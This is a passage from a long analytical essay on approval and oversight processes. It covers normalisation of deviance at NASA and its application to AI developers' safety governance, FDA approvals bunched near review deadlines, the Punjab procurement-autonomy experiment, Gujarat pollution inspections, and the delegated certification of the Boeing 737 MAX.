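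Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage, investigated it, and calculated a margin of safety. Reviewers formally accepted the risk, and the next flight returned safely. Reviewers then judged the next case against the damage already accepted. The review process itself turned each unexpected finding into an approved condition, without anyone having to hide anything or ignore a procedure. Boisjoly took part in this too, and told the Commission that some of the test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

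Vaughan's explanation accounts well for the years before the launch and for why Mulloy and Hardy sincerely defended it afterwards. It accounts less fully for the final evening, because Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch at 26°F as normal, and they said so. The Commission's point about an important customer seems necessary to explain why Marshall reversed the burden of proof and why Thiokol gave way. The claim that nobody broke the rules is also too strong, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Commission found that it had not done so.

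Vaughan's account, though described as revisionist, overlaps with the Commission's. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan went on to explain how conscientious people could accept such risks while following procedure. Reforms such as punishing managers or requiring another signature would therefore not change the process by which people came to accept the risks.

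In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Foam strikes had also become familiar on earlier flights. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) treats the two accidents as examples of the same process. The second accident is important evidence that the problem outlasted the managers of 1986. However, the official report on it is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she wrote much of the chapter comparing the two accidents.

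### From NASA to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply her idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution.
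- People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Divisions between departments keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four factors are present at AI companies. Competitors race to release models, and each release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next. Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on deployment, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. Even a company that completes every check it has promised could therefore drift towards failure.

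They therefore recommend that a developer show that a model is safe before each wider stage of release, instead of proceeding unless someone shows that it is dangerous. They also recommend that staff who object on safety grounds get a written answer, and that their objections go to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the model. A similar rule for objections to the launch would have taken Boisjoly's past Reinartz and Mulloy.

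The evidence about AI companies is much thinner than the evidence about NASA. Barkett and colleagues have no equivalent of the Commission's sworn testimony, and rely on public policies, resignations by safety researchers and reported incidents. They acknowledge that the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They propose a way to tell the difference, but nobody has yet tried it. Companies are probably learning if they revise their safety policies mainly after new findings about risk, and probably normalising if they loosen them mainly after competitors' releases.

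The choice of cases is another weakness, as in any study of accidents alone. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say such cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. The managers on the Challenger call had a similar gap in their evidence. They looked only at flights with damage, so they could not see what set those flights apart.

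## Drug approvals under review deadlines

Researchers can compare hundreds of similar drug approvals, unlike the single decision to launch Challenger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than a thousand new drugs since 1950, and Congress imposed deadlines on its reviews in 1992. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected harm for years after a drug goes on sale.

### The 1992 deadlines

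A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. A team of doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and chemists examines the trial results and the manufacturing methods. The team also settles the dose, the approved uses and the warnings on the label. Hurried reviewers may therefore approve a drug they should have refused, or approve a useful drug at an unsafe dose or without a warning about a dangerous combination.

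Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing drugs. Its critics complained less about refusals than about slow approvals. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, as CTV News explains, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications on time or lose money. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12 months to ten in 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

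The deadline is for a decision, which can be a refusal. If the FDA misses it, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. But a late decision doesn't count towards the 90% target, so the agency has a strong reason to finish in the last weeks before a deadline and much less reason to hurry afterwards.

### Approvals before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its review deadline as at any other time.

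A 2012 follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, shows more clearly that the deadlines caused this. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Among priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the estimated chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as high as in the eighth. Reviews that began before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and at month ten after Congress changed it to ten.

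This is close to a natural experiment. Some other change in the early 1990s might explain why a peak appeared, but it would be unlikely to also explain why the peak moved when the deadline did. The fall after the deadline was less clear under the ten-month rule. The estimated probability of approval roughly halved in month 11, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Seven withdrawals against four

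Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn then asked whether drugs approved just before a deadline caused more problems later. They compared 313 drugs that the FDA reviewed under the deadlines.

| | Approved in the last two months | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 97 | 216 |
| Later withdrawn for safety reasons | 7 | 4 |
| Share withdrawn | 7.2% | 1.9% |

Drugs approved near the deadline included the diabetes drug Rezulin, the cholesterol drug Baycol and the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

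An odds ratio compares the two groups by dividing the odds of withdrawal in one by the odds in the other:

odds ratio = (7 ÷ 90) ÷ (4 ÷ 212) ≈ 4.1

After adjustment for other differences between the drugs, the odds ratio for withdrawal was 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small to a very large increase in those odds.

The interval is wide because the comparison rests on only 11 withdrawals. If these had been spread at random across the 313 drugs, the chance of seven or more falling in the near-deadline group would be about 2.4%. If the FDA had approved two of those seven drugs a few weeks earlier, just outside the two-month window, there would be five withdrawals among 95 near-deadline drugs and six among the other 218. The chance of five or more falling in the near-deadline group at random would be about one in five.

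The length of an FDA drug review showed no relation to later safety problems. If anything mattered, it was whether the approval came just before a deadline. This counts against the view that faster reviews are worse, and it suggests looking at what happens in the final weeks before a deadline.

### The FDA's objections

The FDA disputed the result immediately. Its own statistics also showed more withdrawals among near-deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse if it had doubts about safety.

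The agency also found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes how Carpenter responded in July 2008 with new figures, a 151-page memo and the raw data. He admitted to having missed four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The corrected analysis counted a drug as having a severe problem if it later received a black-box warning or was withdrawn:

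| | Near-deadline drugs with severe problems | Other drugs with severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The corrections reduced the ratio between the groups from more than four to about three. The near-deadline group also shrank from 97 drugs to 88, which suggests that corrected dates moved several drugs across the two-month cutoff. This matters because a couple of drugs can change the comparison.

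The 2012 study repeated the safety analysis with 337 drugs. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the estimates were not much more precise than those from four years earlier. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to have a dosage form discontinued, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

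In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounders (other differences between the groups that could explain the result) and that the data contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. They worked for the agency under criticism, but the FDA had already been right about some of the errors in the first study.

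A later analysis by other researchers helps to settle part of the dispute because it counted more events. According to a BMJ summary, it recorded 123 safety events affecting 71 drugs over a median of 11.7 years. It included 52 drugs approved within 60 days of their deadline, which had 1.9 times as many events as the others (interval 1.2 to 3.1). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had about half as many events as those with longer reviews, which again suggests that a fast review is not dangerous in itself.

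Strong evidence shows that drug approvals bunch near review deadlines. Drugs approved near a deadline probably have more safety problems later, but the difference is smaller than the first study suggested, and too few drugs are withdrawn to measure it by counting withdrawals. Researchers don't yet know whether hurried reviews cause the problems.

### Hurried reviews or harder drugs

The drugs that the FDA approves in the last two months before its deadline are not a random sample. The FDA may approve easy cases early and leave drugs with worrying data until the deadline, and those drugs would cause more problems however carefully anyone reviewed them.

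In the 2008 study, drugs that missed the deadline had a better record than near-deadline drugs. This suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation, because reviewers presumably found the late drugs hardest, so those drugs should have had the worst record. One possible reply is that the FDA had sent many of the late drugs back for more data, which made them safer. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and reported results that supported their main finding.

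Some evidence suggests that reviewers under deadlines skip or rush the last steps of a review, when they usually settle the wording of labels and consult outside experts on advisory committees. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they lacked time to debate applications, and both staff and inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed significantly fewer drugs before approval once the deadlines existed. Drugs approved near the deadline seemed less likely than other drugs to receive a committee review, but this result was significant in only one of two models.

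Woodcock's point about refusal needs an answer, because a refusal would meet the deadline as well as an approval would. One answer is that the consequences of lateness appear sooner than those of error. Everyone can see at once that a decision is late, and fees depend on punctuality. In the BMJ summary, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Anyone judging whether another two weeks of review would be worthwhile therefore lacks quick and clear feedback, which is Kahneman and Klein's second condition for reliable intuition.

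### December, month-ends and holidays

A rush to finish can also happen without a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at when in the year regulators approved drugs, using 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8.3% of them.

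December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% of approvals in other countries. Regulators also approved more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in other ten-day periods, by 46% in the United States and 51% elsewhere. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals in other countries did not. Approvals in Asia rose before Lunar New Year, but the increase was borderline statistically significant. Japan has celebrated the new year on 1 January since 1873, so including Japan in the Asian data probably weakened the test.

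None of these dates is an official deadline. Regulators in different countries have different time limits for each application, and the FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest that regulators like to finish pending work before a new period starts. December was busiest in years when the agencies had approved relatively few drugs in the preceding months. Approvals are also easy to count and publicise, whereas nobody can see the harm that a refusal prevented. Companies and patients protest against refusals, but few people have a reason to oppose an approval.

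Drugs approved in these periods had more reported adverse effects in most of the comparisons:

| Time of approval | Reported adverse effects in the US | Reported adverse effects in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last ten days of a month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

These percentages compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The US figure for December is barely statistically significant, even by the weakest standard commonly used. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, December drugs had about 10% more reported adverse effects, which is consistent with heavier workloads making reviews worse.

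Cohen, Gurun and Li tested several other explanations. The US results persisted when they allowed for the number of prescriptions, which matters because a popular drug generates more reports when more people take it. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than others, as they might have been if regulators saved their hardest cases for that month. To check whether companies timed their applications to reach a tired reviewer at the end of the year, the researchers calculated when each US drug would have been approved if the FDA had taken exactly its official time. They found no December surge in these hypothetical dates, and drugs due in December did not have more adverse effects.

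The Thanksgiving figure is suspiciously large. A busy week seems unlikely to more than double the harm a drug does when most of the review took place months earlier. The paper's appendix reports that drugs approved in the United States in the week before Lunar New Year had about two-thirds more reported deaths, a statistically significant difference. American reviewers had no holiday to prepare for that week, so hurry cannot explain the difference. If such a difference can appear in an irrelevant week, some of the differences around relevant dates may have nothing to do with hurry either.

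The researchers also lacked the dates of refusals. If refusals also rise in December, regulators may be finishing more work of every kind rather than lowering their standards. Outside the United States, the recorded date was when a drug was first registered or launched, so part of the surge there may reflect companies' marketing plans. The December and month-end surges are large and consistent, but the evidence that they harm patients is weaker.

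### An estimate of lives lost

Cohen, Gurun and Li estimated how many people die because of hurried December drug reviews in the United States and Europe. Regulators there approved an average of 77 drugs each December. Drugs approved in other months had an average of about 1,200 reported adverse effects each, and 7.6% of US adverse-effect reports involved a death.

extra reports = 77 × 1,200 × 20% ≈ 18,500

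deaths = 18,500 × 7.6% ≈ 1,400 a year

Other assumptions gave totals of up to 9,000. The calculation attributes the entire 20% difference to hurry. It also counts each report as a death caused by the drug, although a report records only a suspicion and many adverse effects go unreported. People who benefited from getting a drug sooner are left out. The total gives a rough idea of the possible harm if the explanation is right, but it is not evidence for the explanation.

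### Smoothing approvals and checking them again

Cohen, Gurun and Li propose two remedies. The first is to smooth approvals over time, for example by capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. Judging by their figures, this cap would often have no effect in the United States, where an average December has 1.95 times as many approvals as an average month in the rest of the year. It would limit approvals more often elsewhere, where the ratio is about 2.9. A cap would also delay some drugs just because other drugs were ready first.

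The second remedy is a "holding tank" for drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday. Regulators would examine these drugs again after the rush, perhaps in early January, before they went on sale. This would delay a drug by weeks instead of months and focus the extra effort where the researchers think mistakes are most likely.

The success of a second review would depend on who does it and what they look at. Reviewers who had just approved a drug would have little reason to change their minds if they saw the same summary again. A fresh team that concentrated on the dose and the warnings, the parts most likely to suffer in a rush, would have a better chance of finding mistakes. About 42% of US approvals come in the last ten days of a month, so reviewing them all again would require many reviewers. A random sample would need fewer, and comparing it with a sample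 from quieter weeks would show whether rushed reviews contain more mistakes. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

### The vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a programme that aimed to review drugs in one or two months instead of ten to 12 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Drugs qualified by serving at least one of five national priorities, such as affordability, manufacturing in the United States or a large unmet medical need. Companies could submit an application in parts, so that reviewers could begin before it was complete, and they had more contact with FDA staff. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

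The programme also changed who took part in the decision. The review team made a recommendation, and a council discussed it with senior officials. The FDA centre responsible for the drug formally kept the final say, but critics doubted that this was always true in practice. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* describes the council's members as political appointees. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*, Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to take back its voucher for a diabetes drug after a senior official interfered in the review. An internal FDA memo later confirmed the interference.

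By March 2026 the FDA had approved four voucher drugs, all within two months, and rejected one, as BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported. By November the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual.

The programme's future is now doubtful. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, the council had stopped working, and career scientists were again overseeing the timetables for the nine remaining drugs. The health department and the FDA said the pilot was continuing.

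There is no useful evidence yet on whether these approvals were safe. The first came in December 2025, and safety problems usually take years to appear. Twelve drugs would also be too few for a comparison. Officials picked the drugs, so a good safety record might show only that they had picked well. The earlier studies found no general danger in short reviews, but the FDA completed those reviews under a system that let easy applications finish early and difficult ones take longer. The two-month target puts every voucher drug near a deadline, so the earlier findings may not apply.

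### The cost of waiting

Patients can also die waiting for a drug to be approved. One of the first voucher approvals was a combination of two drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial. Each extra month of review would have kept it from patients who could not wait long.

The figures from the 2008 study give a rough idea of when waiting would be worthwhile. Suppose two more months of review would reduce the risk of a safety withdrawal from the 7.2% seen in drugs approved near the deadline to the 1.9% seen in other drugs. Let *H* be the number of people a dangerous drug kills before it is withdrawn, and *B* the number a good drug saves each month.

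lives saved by waiting ≈ (0.072 − 0.019) × *H*

lives lost by waiting = 2 × *B*

Waiting saves more lives than it loses if *H* is more than about 37 times *B*. If a dangerous drug would kill 10,000 people, the FDA should take the extra two months over any drug that saves fewer than about 270 lives a month. This assumes that hurry causes the whole difference between the groups and that two more months would remove it, both of which favour waiting. Even allowing for that, the FDA should wait before approving a painkiller that works about as well as existing ones, because patients lose little by waiting. An effective drug for a fatal cancer might save more lives if approved without the extra two months.

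Another programme, accelerated approval, can save much more time. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, provided that the company confirms the benefit later. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 uses of drugs outside cancer and found that the programme had brought approval forward by about 4.5 years. Three-quarters of the uses eventually received regular approval. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the FDA often added boxed warnings later, but no drug was withdrawn for safety reasons. One use stayed approved for more than 11 years before it was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked.

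Some patients' groups that had campaigned for faster approval came to regret some of the results. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said "We have arrived in hell", because companies were selling toxic drugs without good evidence that they worked. Faster approval can shorten the wait for drugs but also reduce the evidence behind them, so that patients have to find out which ones work by taking them.

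Cohen, Gurun and Li accept that regulators may be too cautious overall, in which case a hurried approval could do more good than harm. But regulators should then relax the standard for every drug, or for those whose patients have the most to lose by waiting, rather than for drugs whose reviews happen to end in the week before Thanksgiving.

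## Moving approval power to procurement officers in Punjab

Government offices in Punjab, Pakistan, paid less for ordinary supplies after researchers shifted power over purchases from the auditors who approved them to procurement officers. An economic model from the 1990s helps explain why requiring approval can harm an organisation.

### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes an approver with formal authority and a proposer who may know more. Several possible projects look alike at first. Both parties investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The approver succeeds with probability *E* and the proposer with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

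The approver's favourite project is worth *B* to the approver, and the proposer's favourite is worth *b* to the proposer. Their interests partly agree, so on average the proposer's favourite is worth α × *B* to the approver, and the approver's favourite is worth β × *b* to the proposer. α and β lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement.

An informed approver picks their own favourite, whatever the proposer recommends. An uninformed approver accepts an informed proposer's recommendation, because α × *B* is better than nothing. If neither knows anything, they do nothing, since a project picked blindly might be very bad. The payoffs are therefore:

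approver's payoff = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − cost of *E*

proposer's payoff = *E* × β × *b* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *b* − cost of *e*

The proposer investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − *E*) × *b* = marginal cost of *e*

The left side shrinks as *E* rises. Proposers gain from their own research only when the approver has not found the answer, so they have less reason to do any when the approver is well informed.

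Suppose that *b* is 1 and that the proposer's effort costs *e*² ÷ 2. The marginal cost is then *e*, so *e* = 1 − *E*. If *B* is 100, the results are as follows, before subtracting the cost of the approver's own investigation:

| Approver's *E* | Proposer's *e* | Approver decides | Passes on the proposer's word | Nothing happens | Value to approver if α = 0.9 | Value to approver if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
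| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 77.6 | 39.2 |

If the approver becomes overloaded and *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the share of projects passing on the proposer's word rises from 4% to 64%. It would rise only to 16% if the proposer's effort stayed at 0.2, but the proposer now investigates much more. The approver still signs everything, but the proposer has most of the real authority. The approvers in the 25 decisions that Mintzberg and colleagues studied were in a similar position, because they often knew a proposal less well than its sponsors did.

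How much this matters depends on α. When the two sides want very different things, an overloaded approver loses more than half the value of the decision. When they mostly agree, the approver does worst in the middle row, because the approver knows enough to discourage the proposer from doing research but too little to make up for the research that is lost.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers more subordinates than they can efficiently supervise. A manager who promises not to interfere will be tempted to break the promise, but subordinates can believe that an overloaded manager has no time to interfere.

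The approver can go further and delegate the formal authority. An informed proposer then chooses and nobody can overrule the choice, so the proposer's effort condition becomes:

(1 − β × *E*) × *b* = marginal cost of *e*

When *E* and β are both 0.5, the proposer's effort rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the approver can no longer substitute a better project and has less reason to investigate.

An approver who keeps the authority can also lose information. Proposers often know something that would make the approver's investigation easier, such as which options to take seriously. In the model, a proposer gains by sharing it only if β is greater than *e*. In the bottom row of the table, where *e* is 0.8, a proposer will therefore withhold this information unless the approver's favourite option is worth more than 80% as much to them as their own favourite.

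### How urgency turns approval into a formality

Aghion and Tirole also consider an approver who can start checking only after the proposal arrives, when every day of checking delays the project. Suppose that the project will be useful for *T* days and that the approver has a constant chance *h* of learning the answer on any day. (In the original model the chance falls as the easy checks run out.) If money next month is worth as much as money today, the approver should stop checking and approve on day *S*, where

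*h* × (1 − α) × (*T* − *S*) = α

The left side is the expected gain from another day of checking, and the right side is the value lost by waiting that day. If *h* is 10% and α is 0.5, the two are equal when ten days of useful life remain. The approver should therefore check a project with 30 days of useful life for up to 20 days, and one with 12 days for up to two. The approver should approve projects with ten days or less without checking them.

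This makes rubber-stamping sensible when a decision is urgent, as long as the project the proposer prefers usually has some value to the approver. The trade-off would be quite different for a project that might do serious harm.

### Who approved purchases in Punjab

Each public office in Punjab has a procurement officer who chooses suppliers and agrees prices. Before the experiment, the officer needed approval from the provincial Accountant General's office before a supplier could be paid. The auditors there checked the paperwork to try to prevent waste and theft. They could also ask for more documents or delay payment.

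Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from one of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, so more checking improves behaviour. Both models apply to buying for an office. An auditor can check whether an officer steals, but the officer must also take the trouble to find a good price, and the auditor's checks may discourage this.

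Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, worked with the provincial government to separate the two. Their experiment covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, whom they assigned at random to four groups:

- Officers with autonomy received a cash fund that they could spend without approval in advance. For other purchases, a fixed checklist limited the documents that auditors could demand.
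- Officers with performance pay could earn bonuses for getting good value for money.
- A third group had both autonomy and performance pay.
- The comparison group carried on under the existing rules.

### Comparing the price of like with like

An officer who pays less for paper may have found a better deal or bought worse paper. Bandiera and colleagues therefore studied generic goods, such as office stationery, and collected detailed descriptions of what each officer bought. They used the descriptions to estimate how much of each price reflected the item's type and quality, and compared what different officers paid for equivalent goods. They also checked whether officers had switched to cheaper varieties.

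Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. Performance pay had little effect on average.

### Why the auditor mattered

Auditors differed widely, which the averages do not show. Unspent budgets in Punjab lapse when the financial year ends in June, so an auditor who has been delaying bills must approve them by then or the money is lost. Bandiera and colleagues used a concentration of approvals at the end of the year as a sign that an auditor tended to delay.

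Bandiera and colleagues found that giving officers autonomy lowered prices more where the auditor tended to delay approving bills. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment has good reason to charge more, so an officer who can pay promptly can negotiate a lower price. Officers had less to gain from avoiding approval where the auditor already approved bills on time.

Performance pay showed the opposite pattern and worked only where the auditor did not delay. The effort condition, which multiplies the proposer's reward by the share of decisions the proposer controls, suggests that a bonus does little for an officer whose prices depend mainly on when someone else signs. Records of officers' time fit this account. Officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where the auditor had been causing delays.

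The approver in Aghion and Tirole's model loses money when a decision is bad, but the auditors in Punjab were employees who spent neither their own money nor their own office's, and a late approval did them little harm. Their power also didn't depend on knowing more about paper or suppliers, because an auditor could control a purchase by not signing. An organisation that adds a reviewer to watch a proposer therefore has to worry about both, and the Punjab results suggest that the reviewer can cost it more than the proposer does.

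### Checking afterwards

*Autonomy*, the researchers' summary for the economics website VoxDev, argues that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy combined with rigorous audits after the purchase. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can step in later. Because stepping in is difficult, the principal does so only when the loss is large, so the agent keeps most of the incentive to investigate.

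The recommendation for "many places" goes beyond what an experiment in one province can show. Where auditors are quick, the same reform might save very little. VoxDev also raises the possibility that autonomy would attract dishonest officers, although taking power away from auditors might attract better applicants for auditor jobs. The experiment gave autonomy to officers already in their posts, so it could not test either possibility. A government that adopted the reform permanently would need to keep comparing prices for years.

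### Choosing which factories to inspect in Gujarat

An organisation that checks afterwards can rarely check everything, so it has to decide what to check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this choice with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator had too many polluting factories for its inspectors to visit each one as often as the rules required, and its staff used their own judgement about where to go.

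J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs field experiments, describes the design. The sample was 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers assigned 481 at random to receive extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another in each of the next three quarters:

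scheduled inspections per year = 1 + 3 × 0.66 ≈ 3

Inspectors had no say in which of these plants got the extra visits. The plants received more than twice as many inspections in total as the other group, but Duflo and colleagues found that compliance improved only slightly.

Pollution limits are a clear case of monitoring, since plants know what they are forbidden to do, so more inspections should have helped. They helped so little probably because many went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself. When the regulator used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

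The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose the targets. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modelled a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random. This figure depends on the model, including its assumption that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution rather than, say, to visit convenient or generous plants. The finding about extreme violators is more direct and supports that assumption.

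Discretion can help a reviewer find more harmful requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten of 100 requests are harmful and a reviewer can examine 20. A random sample will contain two harmful requests on average, so even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will catch only 20% of the ten. A reviewer whose hunches triple the chance of picking a harmful request will catch six on average, or 60%.

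Duflo and colleagues concluded that the Gujarat regulator's information was poor, even though its choices were much better than chance, and that better monitoring of plants would reduce emissions. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found similar room for improvement at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. It used randomly assigned inspections to estimate that a visit reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the next five years. It also estimated that choosing workplaces with a statistical method could have prevented 66% more injuries at the inspected sites for the same cost. Both this estimate and the one from Gujarat come from simulations of what different choices would have achieved.

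Both American and Indian researchers needed randomly assigned inspections to find out how well regulators chose which plants to inspect. Inspectors who visit only the plants they suspect never find out how many other plants are breaking the rules. A few random visits can therefore be worth making, even if each one is less likely than a targeted one to find a violation.

In Punjab and Gujarat, the effect of discretion depended on whether the person who held it had useful information and a reason to act on it. Officers in Punjab used it to look for better prices, and inspectors in Gujarat used it to find dirtier factories, but some of Punjab's auditors used it to cause delays.

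### When mistakes are cheap

Stationery suited the Punjab experiment because it is easy to describe and many offices buy it, so the researchers could compare prices between offices and tell within a year or two whether officers were paying too much. Few organisations could make the same comparison for legal settlements or new computer systems, because no two purchases are alike and a low price may be a bad sign.

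The possible losses were also small. If an officer wastes the entire price of a purchase, the office loses that price and an auditor may later recover some of it. Suppose that autonomy saves 9% of the value of each decision but adds a probability *q* of an error costing *L* times that value. It is worthwhile on average only if

*q* × *L* < 0.09

When *L* is 1, as with a box of paper that never arrives, autonomy saves money overall unless it adds such losses to more than 9% of purchases. When *L* is 1,000, it saves money only if the added risk is below about one in 11,000. An experiment with 600 officers could easily miss a change in risk that small, and nobody could afterwards correct an error that destroyed an aircraft, as in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

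In Aghion and Tirole's model, the approver can accept proposals on trust because the proposer's favourite project never harms the approver. They also briefly consider a case where one of the projects would cause a loss. The approver can then refuse to approve anything until the proposer provides evidence that rules that project out. Even an approver who knows very little can use this rule, but only if the approver can verify the evidence.

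## Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees did most of the approval work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

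Two inquiries reconstructed the certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, in much harsher language than the first report's.

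### How a manufacturer approves its own design

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before anyone can sell or use the aircraft in the United States. The law allows the agency to delegate much of this work, because it has too few staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in most other countries do the same.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and they regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that it created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, it authorises the company instead, and the company chooses the people. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, and it paid and supervised them although they were supposed to act for the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a representative with a question first had to try to settle it inside Boeing, and could contact the FAA directly only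 to clarify an agreed method of meeting a rule. This spared the FAA's specialists many routine enquiries, but also made it harder for them to hear about problems.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and only two technical staff for each aircraft programme. It was supposed to keep the riskiest work, such as reviewing new or safety-critical designs. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX, or 32%, to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the office had at first kept for itself. Boeing then had most of the control over certification in practice, although the FAA kept the formal authority.

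### MCAS at high and low speeds

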